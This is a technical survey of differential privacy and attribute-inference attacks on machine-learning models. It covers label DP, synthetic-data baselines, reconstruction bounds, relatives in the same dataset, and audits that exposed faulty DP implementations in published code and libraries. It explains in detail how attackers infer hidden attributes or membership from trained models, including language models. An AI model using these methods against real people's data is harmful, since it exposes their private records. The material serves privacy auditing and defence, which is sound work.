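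Cynthia Dwork had used a similar argument in 2006 to motivate the definition of DP. She imagined someone who knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average reveals her height to him, even though her height is not in the data. No method could prevent this and still publish a useful average.

Graham Cormode argued in 2011 that a published pattern should count as a privacy risk if it allows more accurate guesses about an individual, whether or not she contributed data. Jayaraman and Evans agree, except that releasing the model adds no risk if the attacker could have learned the pattern from public sources. But hospitals often hold data that nobody outside has seen, and an attacker with 50 records of his own could identify many more people with the hospital's model than without it.

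The two scores suit different decisions, which explains much of the disagreement. A patient deciding whether to let the hospital use her record should care about the first score, because it measures what her choice changes. The hospital, deciding whether to publish the model, should also care about the second. McSherry's view gives it no reason to hesitate before releasing a model that helps strangers pick out members of a minority. But the hospital can't treat every increase in the second score as a violation, because the score also rises when people learn something true and useful from the model.

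If a model leaks individual records, people can withhold theirs, and DP can limit the damage. But Jayaraman and Evans see only two remedies when a model reveals a pattern: restricting access to the model or finding technical ways to limit what it discloses.

Cummings and colleagues note that DP is not designed to stop attribute inference, and warn against mistaking a successful attack for a breach of the guarantee. They write that revealing population statistics may still be a significant concern when the population's data are not public, and mention Pufferfish privacy, a more general framework that researchers have used to protect facts about a whole dataset. An auditor therefore cannot treat a precision of 0.88 on a private census model as evidence against its claimed ε of 1.

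### Guarantees that cover only labels

Sometimes a developer needs to protect only one attribute. For example, an advertising company may know who clicked on an advert and where it appeared, and the only secret is whether the person then bought something. Label DP is a guarantee for such cases. Its neighbouring datasets differ only in the label of one record, which here is "bought" or "did not buy".

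Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* that testing for a person's presence makes no sense when the attacker already knows everyone's features. An auditor has to guess labels instead, so attribute inference is the natural test.

The simplest way to achieve label DP is randomised response, which flips each label with probability π = 1/(1 + e^ε) before anyone trains on it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues calculated how much these noisy labels help an attacker who already believes, from the features, that a person made a purchase with probability η. The increase in his chance of guessing correctly is

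min(η, 1 − η) − π if η lies between π and 1 − π, and 0 otherwise.

At ε = 1, π is about 0.27. If η is 50%, the attacker's chance of being right rises by 23 percentage points. If η is 30%, it rises by 3 points, and if η is 10%, it does not rise at all. In that last case, even a noisy label of "bought" is more likely to be wrong than right, so the attacker still guesses "did not buy". On one of the datasets studied, the average gain at ε = 1 was 0.00095, compared with the general limit on advantage of 0.46.

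A gain of zero doesn't mean that he has learned nothing. If η is 10% and the noisy label is "bought", the probability of a purchase rises to 23%. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore also measure how much his odds change. By Bayes' rule, with δ = 0,

(odds after) / (odds before) = Pr[output | bought] / Pr[output | did not buy] ≤ e^ε.

The ratio in the middle does not contain η, so an auditor who can estimate the ratio gets a lower bound on ε without knowing how predictable the purchase was.

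The second measure also shows a weakness in a popular alternative to label DP. Advertising systems often put people into random groups and publish only the share in each group who bought something. If 5% of people buy and each group has eight members, about two thirds of the groups contain no buyers, and the published share of zero reveals all eight labels. The attacker's success rate hardly changes, because he would have guessed "did not buy" anyway, but the odds he assigns to a purchase fall to zero, which label DP rules out for any finite ε.

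Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared the methods on two real datasets, one from particle physics and one of ad clicks. Flipping labels gave the best balance between privacy and model accuracy by the odds measure, but the methods were about equal by the gain in success rate. Publishing group shares without noise had no significant advantage by either measure.

In 2021, Malek and colleagues had already used guesses about labels to obtain lower bounds on ε for label-private training. Their attacker knew everyone else's label, as the definition of DP permits. This assumption is right for checking a claimed ε, but it does not help compare methods that publish group shares, because someone who knows seven of the eight labels in a group can always work out the last one by subtraction. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker who knows only general statistics about the population.

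### Synthetic data and the problem of the baseline

Attribute inference is also a natural test for synthetic data. Instead of a model, a hospital might publish a table of artificial patients who resemble its real ones. An attacker can find the artificial patient most similar to a woman he knows and guess that she has the same diagnosis. In 2014, the European Union's data protection regulators made inference one of their three criteria for judging anonymised data, but Francis notes that they gave no guidance on how to tell how much inference is too much.

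Choosing a baseline for attribute inference is difficult. In membership inference, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to include a record, so nobody can be right more than half the time without seeing the output. The tester doesn't set a patient's diagnosis at random, so there is no such known limit on guessing it. The right baseline is the accuracy of the best prediction anyone could make without the patient's record, but nobody knows how high that is, and a better learning method might exceed the best accuracy known so far.

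Francis gives the example of an attack that infers people's sex from anonymised data and is right 98% of the time for construction workers. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker has learned nothing about any individual, but a tester who used a baseline of 50% would report a serious leak.

In 2021, the US Census Bureau reported that an attacker could use its published 2010 statistics to infer people's race and ethnicity. The next year, Francis showed that someone could do better by assuming that everyone belonged to the majority group in their block. The bureau's researchers then looked only at people outside the majority and found that they could still infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population.

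The usual baseline for synthetic data comes from running the same attack on a synthetic dataset made without the target. Francis argues that this baseline is too low, because synthetic data are less accurate than real data. He instead sets the baseline with a good predictor trained on the real records of everyone except the target. He also lets the attacker abstain when unsure, so that the test can detect an attack that works on only a few people. With this method, he found a risk in over 25% of the attacks that the older method had labelled safe. Since a higher baseline makes any attack look weaker, he probably found these additional risks mainly because the attacker could abstain.

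A baseline can also be too high. If a couple share a bank account, a predictor trained on the husband's record may guess the wife's attributes from it, and the tester would mistake that for a general pattern. Francis tested this by copying target records into the training data, and found that the copies could raise the baseline considerably. Settings that reduced overfitting mostly fixed the problem, but when there were no copies, they lowered the baseline by about 10%, which makes leaks look larger than they are.

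Even with a reliable baseline, the tester has to decide how to measure the attack's improvement over it. Rises from 10% to 30% and from 75% to 95% are both 20 percentage points, but the second makes the inference much harder for the target to deny. Francis divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible from that baseline, which gives 0.22 for the first and 0.8 for the second. This measure is less reliable when the baseline is close to 100%, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% scores 0.9 but could easily be a measurement error.

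A tester who only wants to check a claimed ε can avoid the baseline problem by choosing the attribute at random. He takes a patient's record, tosses a coin to decide which of two diagnoses to enter, trains the model and guesses which one he used. Knowledge of the population no longer helps, so the baseline is exactly 50%, and he can calculate a lower bound on the ε for replacement in the usual way. Annamalai and colleagues list attribute inference among the attacks that an audit can use, although the definition of DP corresponds most directly to membership inference. The drawback of the coin toss is that many records will carry a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient. Such records tend to stand out, so the tester learns how much the algorithm can leak, but not how well it protects patients' real diagnoses.

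## When protecting whole records protects single attributes

A hospital may tell its patients that nobody can recover their records from its model, and a patient may conclude that her diagnosis is safe too. She is right if the hospital means that nobody can tell from the model which of two versions of her record was in the training data, because the model then cannot leak any attribute of the record. But if the hospital means only that nobody can reconstruct the record exactly, an attacker could still infer her diagnosis from the model almost with certainty.

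### Versions of a record that nobody can tell apart

Suppose the attacker knows everything about the woman except one attribute, which has m possible values. Call the corresponding versions of her record z₁ to z_m, and let R be the other patients' records. Before he sees the model, he gives version z_i a probability p_i, based on her other attributes and on what he knows about the population. He then sees the model and names a value. Let S_i be the set of models for which he names value i. His chance of being right is

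success = Σ p_i · Pr[M(R + z_i) ∈ S_i].

Changing z_i into z_j replaces one record, so the guarantee for replacement applies. If ε and δ are both zero, the model has the same distribution whichever version it was trained on. The probability that it falls in S_i is then a number g_i that doesn't depend on the true version, and these numbers add up to 1. The attacker's success rate is Σ p_i · g_i, which is a weighted average of the p_i and cannot exceed the largest of them. He would do at least as well if he ignored the model and guessed the most likely value.

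The proof works for any attribute, and for several at once. Changing her diagnosis, prescriptions and blood counts together still replaces only one record. The same ε therefore covers all these related attributes, without being multiplied by their number.

A model with ε = 0 has learned nothing from anyone's data, so a useful model needs a positive ε. Yeom and colleagues covered this case by proving that any attribute attack can be turned into a membership attack with the same advantage (Theorem 6). Suppose an attacker has a patient's full record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. He gives everything except the diagnosis to the attribute attack, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the attack names the right diagnosis. If the attribute attack is right for 70% of the patients in the training data and 60% of other people, the membership attack has a true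 positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 60%. Both attacks then have an advantage of 0.10, the difference between the two rates.

Any limit on membership advantage therefore also limits attribute advantage. With ε = 1 for replacement and δ = 0, neither can exceed 0.46. The theorem applies only to the score that compares people in the training data with other people, not to the one that compares the attacker with someone who has no model.

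For an attribute with m equally likely values, Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, proved a tighter limit that holds for any attack:

attribute advantage ≤ the smaller of (e^ε − 1)/m and ((m − 1)/m) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, this is 0.23 for two values and 0.17 for ten.

### From membership back to attributes

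In the other direction, the attacker knows the rest of the patient's record and uses a membership attack to infer her diagnosis. He picks one of the m possible diagnoses at random, completes her record with it and runs the membership attack. If the answer is "in", he names that diagnosis; otherwise he gives no answer. Theorem 7 of Yeom and colleagues shows that his attribute advantage is exactly 1/m times the advantage of the membership attack. A membership advantage of 0.3 gives an attribute advantage of 0.15 for an attribute with two values and 0.003 for one with a hundred. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues point out that this makes the method weak for surnames and addresses. The factor 1/m applies only to this method and doesn't limit other attribute attacks.

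Even the 0.15 may overstate what the attacker has learned. Suppose the membership attack ignores the diagnosis field. It then outputs "in" equally often for the right and wrong diagnoses, so when the attacker names one of two diagnoses, he is right half the time. His advantage is still 0.15 because he names a diagnosis more often for members than for other people, and the score counts a missing answer as wrong. A membership attack reveals an attribute only if it outputs "in" more often for the true version of a record than for a false one.

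### A safe record with an exposed attribute

Exact reconstruction of a record can fail almost every time even when one attribute is almost completely exposed. Suppose each patient's record consists of ten yes/no answers, independent and equally likely to be yes or no, and one of them is whether the patient carries a certain gene variant. The hospital publishes only that answer for each patient, flipping it with probability 1/(1 + e^5), or about 0.7%. This satisfies DP with ε = 5 under replacement of one record.

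An attacker who trusts the published answer will be right about the variant 99.3% of the time. He still has to guess the other nine answers, so his chance of getting the whole record right is 0.993/512, or about 0.2%. Without the publication, it would have been 0.1%. A hospital that tested only for exact reconstruction would find that 99.8% of attempts failed.

Another algorithm with the same ε publishes a complete set of ten answers, which is the patient's true record with probability 12.7% and each of the 1,023 false ones with probability 0.085%. The ratio between these probabilities is e^5, as DP allows. An attacker recovers the whole record about 65 times as often as with the previous algorithm, but he is right about the gene variant only 56% of the time. A patient who worries about the variant should prefer this algorithm, although it looks far worse in a test of exact reconstruction.

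Counting near misses as successes doesn't solve the problem. When the hospital publishes only the gene variant, the attacker gets 5.5 of the ten answers right on average, compared with 5 for blind guessing. The leak looks minor because the average doesn't show which answer was revealed.

### How the limit depends on the attacker's starting point

The same ε can protect a whole record and leave an attribute exposed because the attacker starts from different odds. Suppose he gives some guess a probability p of being right before he sees the model. Take δ = 0. For any particular model he then sees, the worst case is that every version of the record that would make him wrong was e^ε times less likely to produce it. By Bayes' rule,

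success ≤ p/(p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε)) = e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

Swanberg and colleagues proved this limit, again for replacement, and extended it to attacks on many people at once. The attacker can guess an attribute, a whole record or anything close enough to the record to count as a success. With p = 1/2, the formula becomes the familiar limit for even odds. The table gives the limit for a yes/no attribute with even odds, for a value that one person in 100 has, and for a random nine-digit number.

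| ε | p = 1/2 | p = 1/100 | p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 1 in 368 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 1 in 45,000 |

At ε = 10, the guarantee makes recovering the nine-digit number very unlikely but allows near certainty about the yes/no attribute. A developer who sees reconstruction attacks fail at such an ε learns very little about how well single attributes are protected. At ε = 5, both algorithms for the ten answers reach the guarantee's limit, one for the gene variant (p = 1/2) and the other for the whole record (p = 1/1,024).

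Swanberg and colleagues applied the idea to secrets in the training text of language models. They measured an attack's advantage as (success − p)/(1 − p), which is how much of the possible improvement over the baseline success rate p the attack achieves. With δ = 1/100,000, keeping this advantage below 0.05 for the most likely secret of each kind required an ε of at most 17.8 for a random nine-digit number, 2.37 for a person's name and 0.25 for a nine-digit password chosen by a person.

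The difference between the two kinds of nine-digit secret arises because many people choose 123456789 as their password. Swanberg and colleagues therefore modelled passwords with Zipf's law, under which a few values are extremely common. For names, they used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how well the surrounding text predicts each name in passages from the company Enron's emails. The formula implies a prior probability of about 18% for the most likely password and about 0.5% for the most likely name. A yes/no diagnosis with even odds would need an even smaller ε, about 0.1.

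People with common secrets therefore get less protection from the same model, a difference that an auditor who plants only random numbers would miss. At ε = 1, the limit on the advantage was 0.24 for the most likely password and far below 0.05 for the median one.

The limit may somewhat overstate the risk when some secrets are likelier than others. Swanberg and colleagues compared it with the success of the best possible attack on plain Gaussian noise. The two matched almost perfectly when all secrets were equally likely, but a gap remained for passwords and names. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 planted secrets, each chosen from ten new tokens, and tried to recover them from the finished model. At ε = 10, this attack did much worse than the best possible one. They suggest that the model may have forgotten some secrets it learned early in training, which an attacker who sees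 only the final weights would miss.

### What the reconstruction bounds limit

Other researchers have bounded reconstruction in different ways, and not all of their bounds are informative about attributes. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, considered an attacker who knows every training record but one. Such an attacker can calculate the missing record directly from a logistic regression model. For neural networks, the researchers trained a second network that takes the model's weights as input and produces the missing record.

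They also showed that DP limits the probability of reconstructing the record to within a chosen error. According to Guerra-Balboa and colleagues, the limit is e^ε · p, where p is the best chance of coming that close without the model. For a random nine-digit number, this is almost the same as the exact limit above. For a yes/no attribute with even odds, the limit exceeds 100% once ε is above 0.7, so it protects whole records much better than single attributes. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) warns that the chosen error and the probability of reaching it may not be informative by themselves, because both depend heavily on the data and the error measure.

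*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes and Mahloujifar, 2023) derived a limit on reconstruction specific to DP-SGD and presented an attack whose success matched it. It showed that different training settings with the same ε and δ can allow very different rates of reconstruction. A developer who wants to prevent reconstruction therefore can't rely on ε and δ alone, just as the two algorithms for the ten answers couldn't be ranked by their shared ε.

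*Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, 2024) treats DP-SGD as a noisy channel that carries a secret from the training data to the intermediate models. It gives simple formulas that bound the success of membership inference without using ε and δ, and a separate, data-dependent bound for attribute inference that doesn't use them either.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use the whole trade-off curve f instead of a single ε. For all three risks in their title, they proved that

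success ≤ 1 − f(p),

where p is the best success rate without the model's output. The formula also works directly with an add/remove guarantee. With ε = 2 for adding or removing a record, the general conversion to replacement allows an attacker to be right 98% of the time about two equally likely diagnoses. The new formula lowers this to 93%.

The gain is larger for algorithms that add Gaussian noise. The state-level data from the 2020 US Census satisfy DP with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard analysis using only these two numbers allows an attribute attack to improve on its baseline by more than 99 percentage points. Using the full curve lowers this limit to 52 points. Kulynych and colleagues report a limit of under 0.001 points for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, but this is smaller than their own formula gives. On a Gaussian curve with a maximum improvement of 52 points, a guess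 that starts with a 0.01% chance of being right can reach about 1%, compared with the 80% that ε alone would allow.

All these limits apply to the probability that an attack succeeds, so success has to be defined in advance. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) instead bound the attacker's average error. They argue that a success threshold suits secrets that are harmful only when recovered almost exactly, but that even a blurred reconstruction of a face can be harmful. They use the sampling rate and the noise in DP-SGD to calculate a limit on how many bits of information training can reveal about a record. They then combine this limit with the uncertainty about the record before training to bound the error.

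A simple case shows why the choice of what to measure matters. Suppose a record has m independent, normally distributed attributes with standard deviation s, and training reveals at most γ bits about it. The typical error per attribute, averaged over the whole record, is then at least

s/2^(γ/m).

With 100 attributes and γ = 3 bits, the attacker can reduce his overall error by only 2%. But all three bits may concern the same attribute, and his error on that attribute can then fall to an eighth, because the formula applies with m = 1. The analyst can measure error in an image's pixels, in features that reflect how people see the image, or in a single attribute. Bourne and Allison tested pixels and perceptual features on four image datasets and found that some error remained unavoidable even at ε above 10, but those results don't show that any single attribute of a face is safe.

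### Attacks that cannot separate near neighbours

In experiments, attacks often detect that someone was in the training data without being able to infer a hidden attribute. Zhao and Bhaskar (2019), in *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models*, attacked neural networks trained on two datasets. One recorded the places people had visited and the other their purchases, both as long lists of yes/no features. They measured membership inference by the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for blind guessing. Their attack used the model's highest confidence score and reached an AUC of 0.87 on the location data and between 0.55 and 0.79 on the purchases.

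The non-members in this test were very different from anyone in the training data. To infer an attribute, the attacker has to distinguish a true record from a version with one or a few features changed. Zhao and Bhaskar created such versions of training records, and the AUC fell to nearly 0.5.

In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with five membership attacks, added image data from CIFAR, and found the same result for all five attacks. When fewer than five features differed, the AUC of the confidence attack was below 0.6. On the location data, the AUC of Yeom and colleagues' loss attack was close to that of guessing when one to three features differed and reached 0.7 when ten did. Training the attacks on near neighbours didn't help.

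The team then tried to infer attributes. For the location and purchase data, they hid the 15 most informative features of a record, filled them in all 32,768 possible ways and chose the version that a membership attack rated most likely to be in the training data. The advantage over the same attack on people outside the training data was at most 0.0067. When the team also accepted answers with up to seven of the 15 features wrong, the advantage rose to as much as 0.16. The attacks did slightly better when only one feature was hidden, but still had little success.

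These results are compatible with Theorem 7. The attacker in that theorem can gain an advantage by staying silent about people who seem to be non-members, whereas this attacker must always choose a version. The models gave nearly the same output for a training record and its near neighbours, so the choice was almost random. Zhao and colleagues also explain why Yeom and colleagues had more success with attributes in the warfarin data. That model predicted a number, and a patient's exact dose gives the attacker more information than the class labels in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

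Zhao and colleagues proved that an attacker who can infer attributes can also separate members from near neighbours, provided that some of these neighbours are as plausible as the real record. Attribute inference would therefore be impossible if nobody could separate them, but the experiments show only that five particular attacks could not. Unlike LiRA, none of the five runs a separate test for each record, and an average over 1,000 members can hide a few who are badly exposed. The models had no DP guarantee, so nothing rules out a better attack. The later poisoning attack by Tramèr and colleagues, for example, did infer some people's gender from models trained without DP. A small ε for replacement would limit all such attacks, including ones not yet invented.

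### Guarantees for selected attributes

If only a few attributes are sensitive, a developer can protect those and leave the rest of the record public. Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, call this feature differential privacy. The developer chooses a function Ψ that returns the public part of a record. Under replacement, two datasets then count as neighbours only if they differ in one record and the old and new versions, x and x′, have the same public part:

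Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′).

The rest of the definition of DP stays the same. If the public part is everything except the label, this is label DP. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that an attacker who already knows the public part can infer the private attributes with probability at most 1 − f(p), where p is the attacker's best chance of success from the public part alone. Ordinary DP with the same parameters gives the same limit, so the private attributes lose no protection against this attack.

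The benefit is a more accurate model. Mahloujifar and colleagues split the training loss into two parts: one that depends only on public features, and the remainder. They clip and add noise only to the gradient of the remainder, which is smaller if the public part predicts the loss well. Each step also needs a separate random batch for each gradient. If both came from the same batch, the public gradient could reveal whose records were in it, and DP-SGD relies on keeping that uncertain.

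In one experiment, they trained an image generator on animal faces with ε = 8 and treated a blurred version of each picture as public. They measured image quality by the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. The FID was 286.7 with ordinary DP and 101.9 with the weaker guarantee. The benefit was smaller on a dataset of online adverts, where the private features contained nearly all the useful information.

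This kind of guarantee need not limit membership inference. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of car photographs in which only the licence plate is private. Someone who sees a picture of the Batmobile can tell whose car it is without the plate. In medicine, the public part can also reveal the private attribute. If a hospital protects HIV diagnoses but treats prescriptions as public, the model may reveal that a patient takes HIV drugs. This doesn't break the guarantee, which only limits what an attacker learns beyond the public part, and the prescriptions alone could make him almost certain of the diagnosis. Ordinary DP would protect the prescriptions and the diagnosis together.

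Automatic tools add another risk. If software that blurs licence plates misses one, the plate becomes part of the public data and the guarantee no longer covers it.

### Relatives in the same dataset

Even a guarantee for whole records can protect an attribute less than ε suggests if other people's records contain the same information, as can happen with a family's genomes. Swanberg and colleagues assume that the unknown records are independent, and warn that the usual protection fails when they are not.

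Suppose a hospital's dataset includes identical twins, and the hospital publishes whether each patient carries a gene variant, using randomised response with ε = 2. Each published answer is true with probability 88%. If one twin carries the variant, so does the other, so an attacker who knows they are twins has two noisy answers to the same question. If the odds were even beforehand and the two answers agree, he can be 98% sure. Each record still has the protection DP promises, but learning whether one twin carries the variant means learning it for the other too. The relevant guarantee is therefore the one for a group of two, which has ε = 4 and allows at most this 98% certainty.

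A patient shares only part of her DNA with each parent or sibling, so each of their records reveals less about her, but the records of a large family can together make up for this. Withholding her own record doesn't fully protect her, because the attacker can still learn about her from theirs. An attacker who already knows her relatives' genomes gains nothing more from their presence in the data. His starting probability p is higher, and the limit applies from that higher value.

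An audit wouldn't reveal the problem if the tester set one twin's variant by a coin toss, because the toss would break the link between the two records.

A hospital can instead treat each household or family as a single record, which Swanberg and colleagues' framework allows. In DP-SGD, it would clip the combined gradient of all the family's members, so a large family would have no more influence on the model than a single patient. The hospital would need to know who is related to whom and, for genomes, decide how distant a relative can be and still count as family.

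## Using the attacks to find faulty implementations

An audit can disprove a claimed ε but cannot confirm it. If the measured lower bound is higher than the claimed ε, and both refer to the same kind of neighbouring datasets, the claim is false at the audit's confidence level. The bound doesn't show where the mistake is. The proof may be wrong, the code may not do what the proof describes, or someone may have run correct code with settings that the proof doesn't cover.

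### Noise 4,096 times too weak

In 2022, Stevens and colleagues published backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD, together with their code. The method reached 98.9% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits at a claimed ε of 0.21 (with δ = 1/100,000), an ε about 30 times smaller than that of earlier methods. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that the privacy claim was false.

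The auditors planted a single image in the training data. To choose it, they mislabelled 25 images from the MNIST test set, trained 1,000 models with each, and kept the image that gave the highest lower bound, adding a checkerboard pattern to one corner. They used 2,000 more models to choose a threshold for the loss on this image. To avoid selection bias, they then discarded these models and trained 100,000 new ones with the image and 100,000 without it.

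The attack classified 4,922 of the models trained with the image as "in", along with 174 of the others. That gives a lower bound on ε of 2.79, about 13 times the claimed value, with a chance of error below one in ten billion. The project took more than 250,000 models and 50 hours on eight graphics processors, but the team notes that 1,000 models would have refuted the claim at 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one processor. A claimed ε as low as 0.21 can be refuted with relatively few models if the true value is much higher.

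The mistake was in the code, which averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, dividing each image's gradient by 4,096, before it clipped the gradients. One image could still shift the total by the full clipping cap, but the code scaled the noise as if one image could shift the total by only 1/4,096 of the cap. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less accurate.

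A simple check of the gradient's length would have caught this mistake. If one record can change a batch's gradient by at most s, the gradient of B records can't be longer than B · s, but in this program it was. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

The noise was too weak for every record, so the other attacks could have exposed the fault too. Membership inference on an ordinary digit would probably have needed many more models, because adding one correctly labelled digit hardly changes the model. For attribute inference, a tester could have trained some models on the same image with the right label and others with the wrong one, then guessed which label was used to train each model. That would probably have worked about as well as planting the image, because the wrong label makes the image stand out.

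### Looking inside the program

After refuting the claim, the team still had to read the code to find the fault that made it false. In February 2026, Cebere and colleagues released a tool built to locate such faults as well as detect them.

A differentially private program consists mostly of ordinary code that shouldn't depend on anyone's record, plus a few functions that take private data and add noise. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records the input, settings and output of every noise function. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, but makes each noise function return its output from the first run. The ordinary code receives the same information in both runs, so it should do the same thing. If it doesn't, private data has reached it by some other route.

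The tool also compares the inputs that each noise function receives in the two runs. If the program adds enough noise to hide a change of 1 in some total, but the two recorded totals differ by 2, the noise is too weak. Detecting this takes only two runs and no statistics. If the developers don't trust a noise function, the tool can run it many times on its two recorded inputs to estimate how much it leaks.

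Cebere and colleagues applied this to 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 violations. The table describes the main faults.

| Library | Fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values, then computes covariances from the original data anyway |
| SmartNoise SQL | Leaves a logarithm out of the formula that adds up ε |
| Synthcity | Adds no noise at all under one setting; bases a decision on a score without noise |
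| Diffprivlib | Ignores the upper limit of each attribute when scaling noise; reads the list of classes from the private data |
| Private-PGM | Underestimates how far one record can shift a score |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy calculations but counts the ε of one; chooses some steps from unprotected statistics |
| dpmm | Reads the range of each attribute from the private data |
| Opacus | Derives the batch size from the exact number of records |

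The tests found no violations in the parts they covered of JAX-Privacy, PipelineDP, OpenDP and Google's differential privacy library. The other libraries may contain more faults than the tests found, because testing of each algorithm stopped at its first fault.

A tester who saw only the outputs could easily find some of these faults, but only with the right record. Diffprivlib's logistic regression takes its list of possible diagnoses from the patients' records. If one patient has a disease that nobody else has, the disease is on the list only when her record is in the data. Membership inference on her record would succeed every time, and so would guessing whether she has that disease or a common one. The same attacks on a patient with a common disease would reveal nothing. The SmartNoise SDK fault appears only when a record is outside the permitted range. Real data might contain one, such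 as a patient whose age someone typed as 999, but a tester who plants records is much more likely to test such a value.

Attacks on the outputs would probably miss other faults. MOSTLY AI's software can use up twice the ε it reports. A tester can detect this only with a lower bound above half the true ε, which few attacks on finished models achieve. The SmartNoise SQL fault made the reported ε too high, so there was no excess leakage for an attack to detect. The tool revealed the fault because its own estimate of ε was far below the library's.

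Cebere and colleagues also tried infinite values and NaN ("not a number"), which software often uses for missing measurements. Comparing anything with NaN usually returns "false", so a rule such as "if the value exceeds the cap, reduce it" leaves NaN unchanged. One patient's missing blood pressure could then turn a published average into NaN and reveal that her record was in the data. Of the libraries they tested this way, only Google's handled such values correctly throughout.

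The tool can also miss faults. Developers have to mark the noise functions and the variables that shouldn't change, and the tool checks only the datasets it is given. If a tester ran it on the faulty counting program with counts of 499 and 500, the program would add noise both times and the tool would report no problem.

### Dividing by a number that depends on the patient

The fault in Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, looks minor. Opacus calculates the expected batch size from the number of training records, N, but N is private under the add/remove definition because adding or removing a record changes it. A user had reported the problem more than two years earlier. An audit on a small dataset had measured an ε of about 2.5 where Opacus stated 1.2, but on large datasets the stated ε had seemed right.

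Wang, Cui and colleagues argued in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (May 2026) that the problem goes well beyond small datasets. They dispute the usual proof's assumption that each training step outputs a noisy sum of gradients, because real programs divide that sum by a batch size before updating the model.

Leaving out the divisor is harmless if it is a fixed number, because dividing by a constant uses no private data. But many programs divide by q · N, where N is the number of records and q is the probability of including each one in a batch. Removing a record changes N, and so slightly changes the spread of the noise in the model's update. With five records instead of four, the spread is a fifth smaller.

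An attacker can measure this spread because each model parameter gets its own random noise. With n parameters, the estimate from one step has a typical error of about 1/√(2n), which is 7% for 100 parameters and 0.06% for 1.5 million. Larger models therefore leak more in this way, even though the standard ε doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One dataset contained four randomly chosen images, and its neighbour contained the same four plus a fifth. They set the noise to σ = 10, which should give very strong privacy under the standard analysis. To guess which dataset had produced each update, they rescaled the update as if it came from each dataset in turn and checked which version looked like standard normal noise. They ran 10,000 trials for each result. At 95% confidence,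 all four methods leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. In tests on artificial data, the excess grew with the number of parameters and was large at 100 parameters or more.

Four images are too few to train a useful model, and the audit took too much computation to run on large datasets, so the team relied on theory for those. With 60,000 images, removing one changes the spread of the noise by only 0.0017%, so an attacker could learn very little from one step even with 1.5 million parameters. But the standard guarantee allows even less at these settings, and the team calculates that it is noticeably too optimistic for the methods that divide by q · N. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows which records are in each batch, so the team calls these cases potential violations, except when every batch contains the whole dataset.

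Rounding can make the leak much larger. Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number. With q = 0.005, a dataset of 140,199 records gives a divisor of 700, and one more record raises it to 701. The spread of the noise then changes by 0.14%, more than twice the attacker's typical error in estimating it with 1.5 million parameters. For datasets of 140,198 and 140,199 records, the divisor is 700 both times, so a tester who chose that pair would not find the leak.

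Membership inference on a tiny dataset chosen by the tester exposed this fault. Attribute inference would have missed it, because changing a patient's diagnosis does not change N. The planted gradients used in earlier audits would probably have missed it too, because the tester looks only along the direction of the planted gradient and ignores the spread of the noise in other directions.

This matters less if N isn't secret. According to Wang and colleagues, the original analysis of DP-SGD assumed that the attacker doesn't know the expected batch size. For a hospital that publishes its number of patients, a guarantee that covers replacing a record may be enough, since replacement doesn't change N. If the hospital wants a guarantee that covers adding or removing a record, it can fix the divisor before looking at the data, which requires no extra noise. Cebere and colleagues similarly recommend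 that libraries ask the user for the dataset's size, or release it with noise and count that release toward the privacy budget.

### Shuffling instead of sampling

DP-SGD's proof also assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently. Most machine learning software instead shuffles the records and cuts the list into batches of equal size. This is faster because hardware runs best with fixed batch sizes. Developers often shuffle their data but report the ε for Poisson sampling.

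When records are shuffled, an attacker knows that each one appears exactly once in each pass through the data. Under Poisson sampling, a record may appear several times or not at all, and this uncertainty hides it better.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. In their worst case, the target's gradient is +1 and everyone else's is −1, so the batch with the target adds up to 2 more than the others. If a blank record with gradient 0 replaces the target, its batch adds up to 1 more. The tester doesn't know which batch contains the record, so they calculate how likely the observed noisy sums would be for each possible batch, first with the target and then with the blank record. They add up the likelihoods for each case and compare the two totals.

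The team took 101 combinations of settings from two published projects, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The first project's paper said it used shuffling. The second project's paper didn't mention shuffling, but its code used a standard data loader that shuffles. In about two thirds of the combinations, the lower bound exceeded the reported ε. The largest gap was for a language model with a reported ε of 3 and a lower bound of 12.73. For an image classifier with a reported ε of 7.53, the bound was 13.54. These figures come from a simplified simulation with worst-case gradients. They refute the privacy analysis, but they don't show that the released models leaked that much about anyone.

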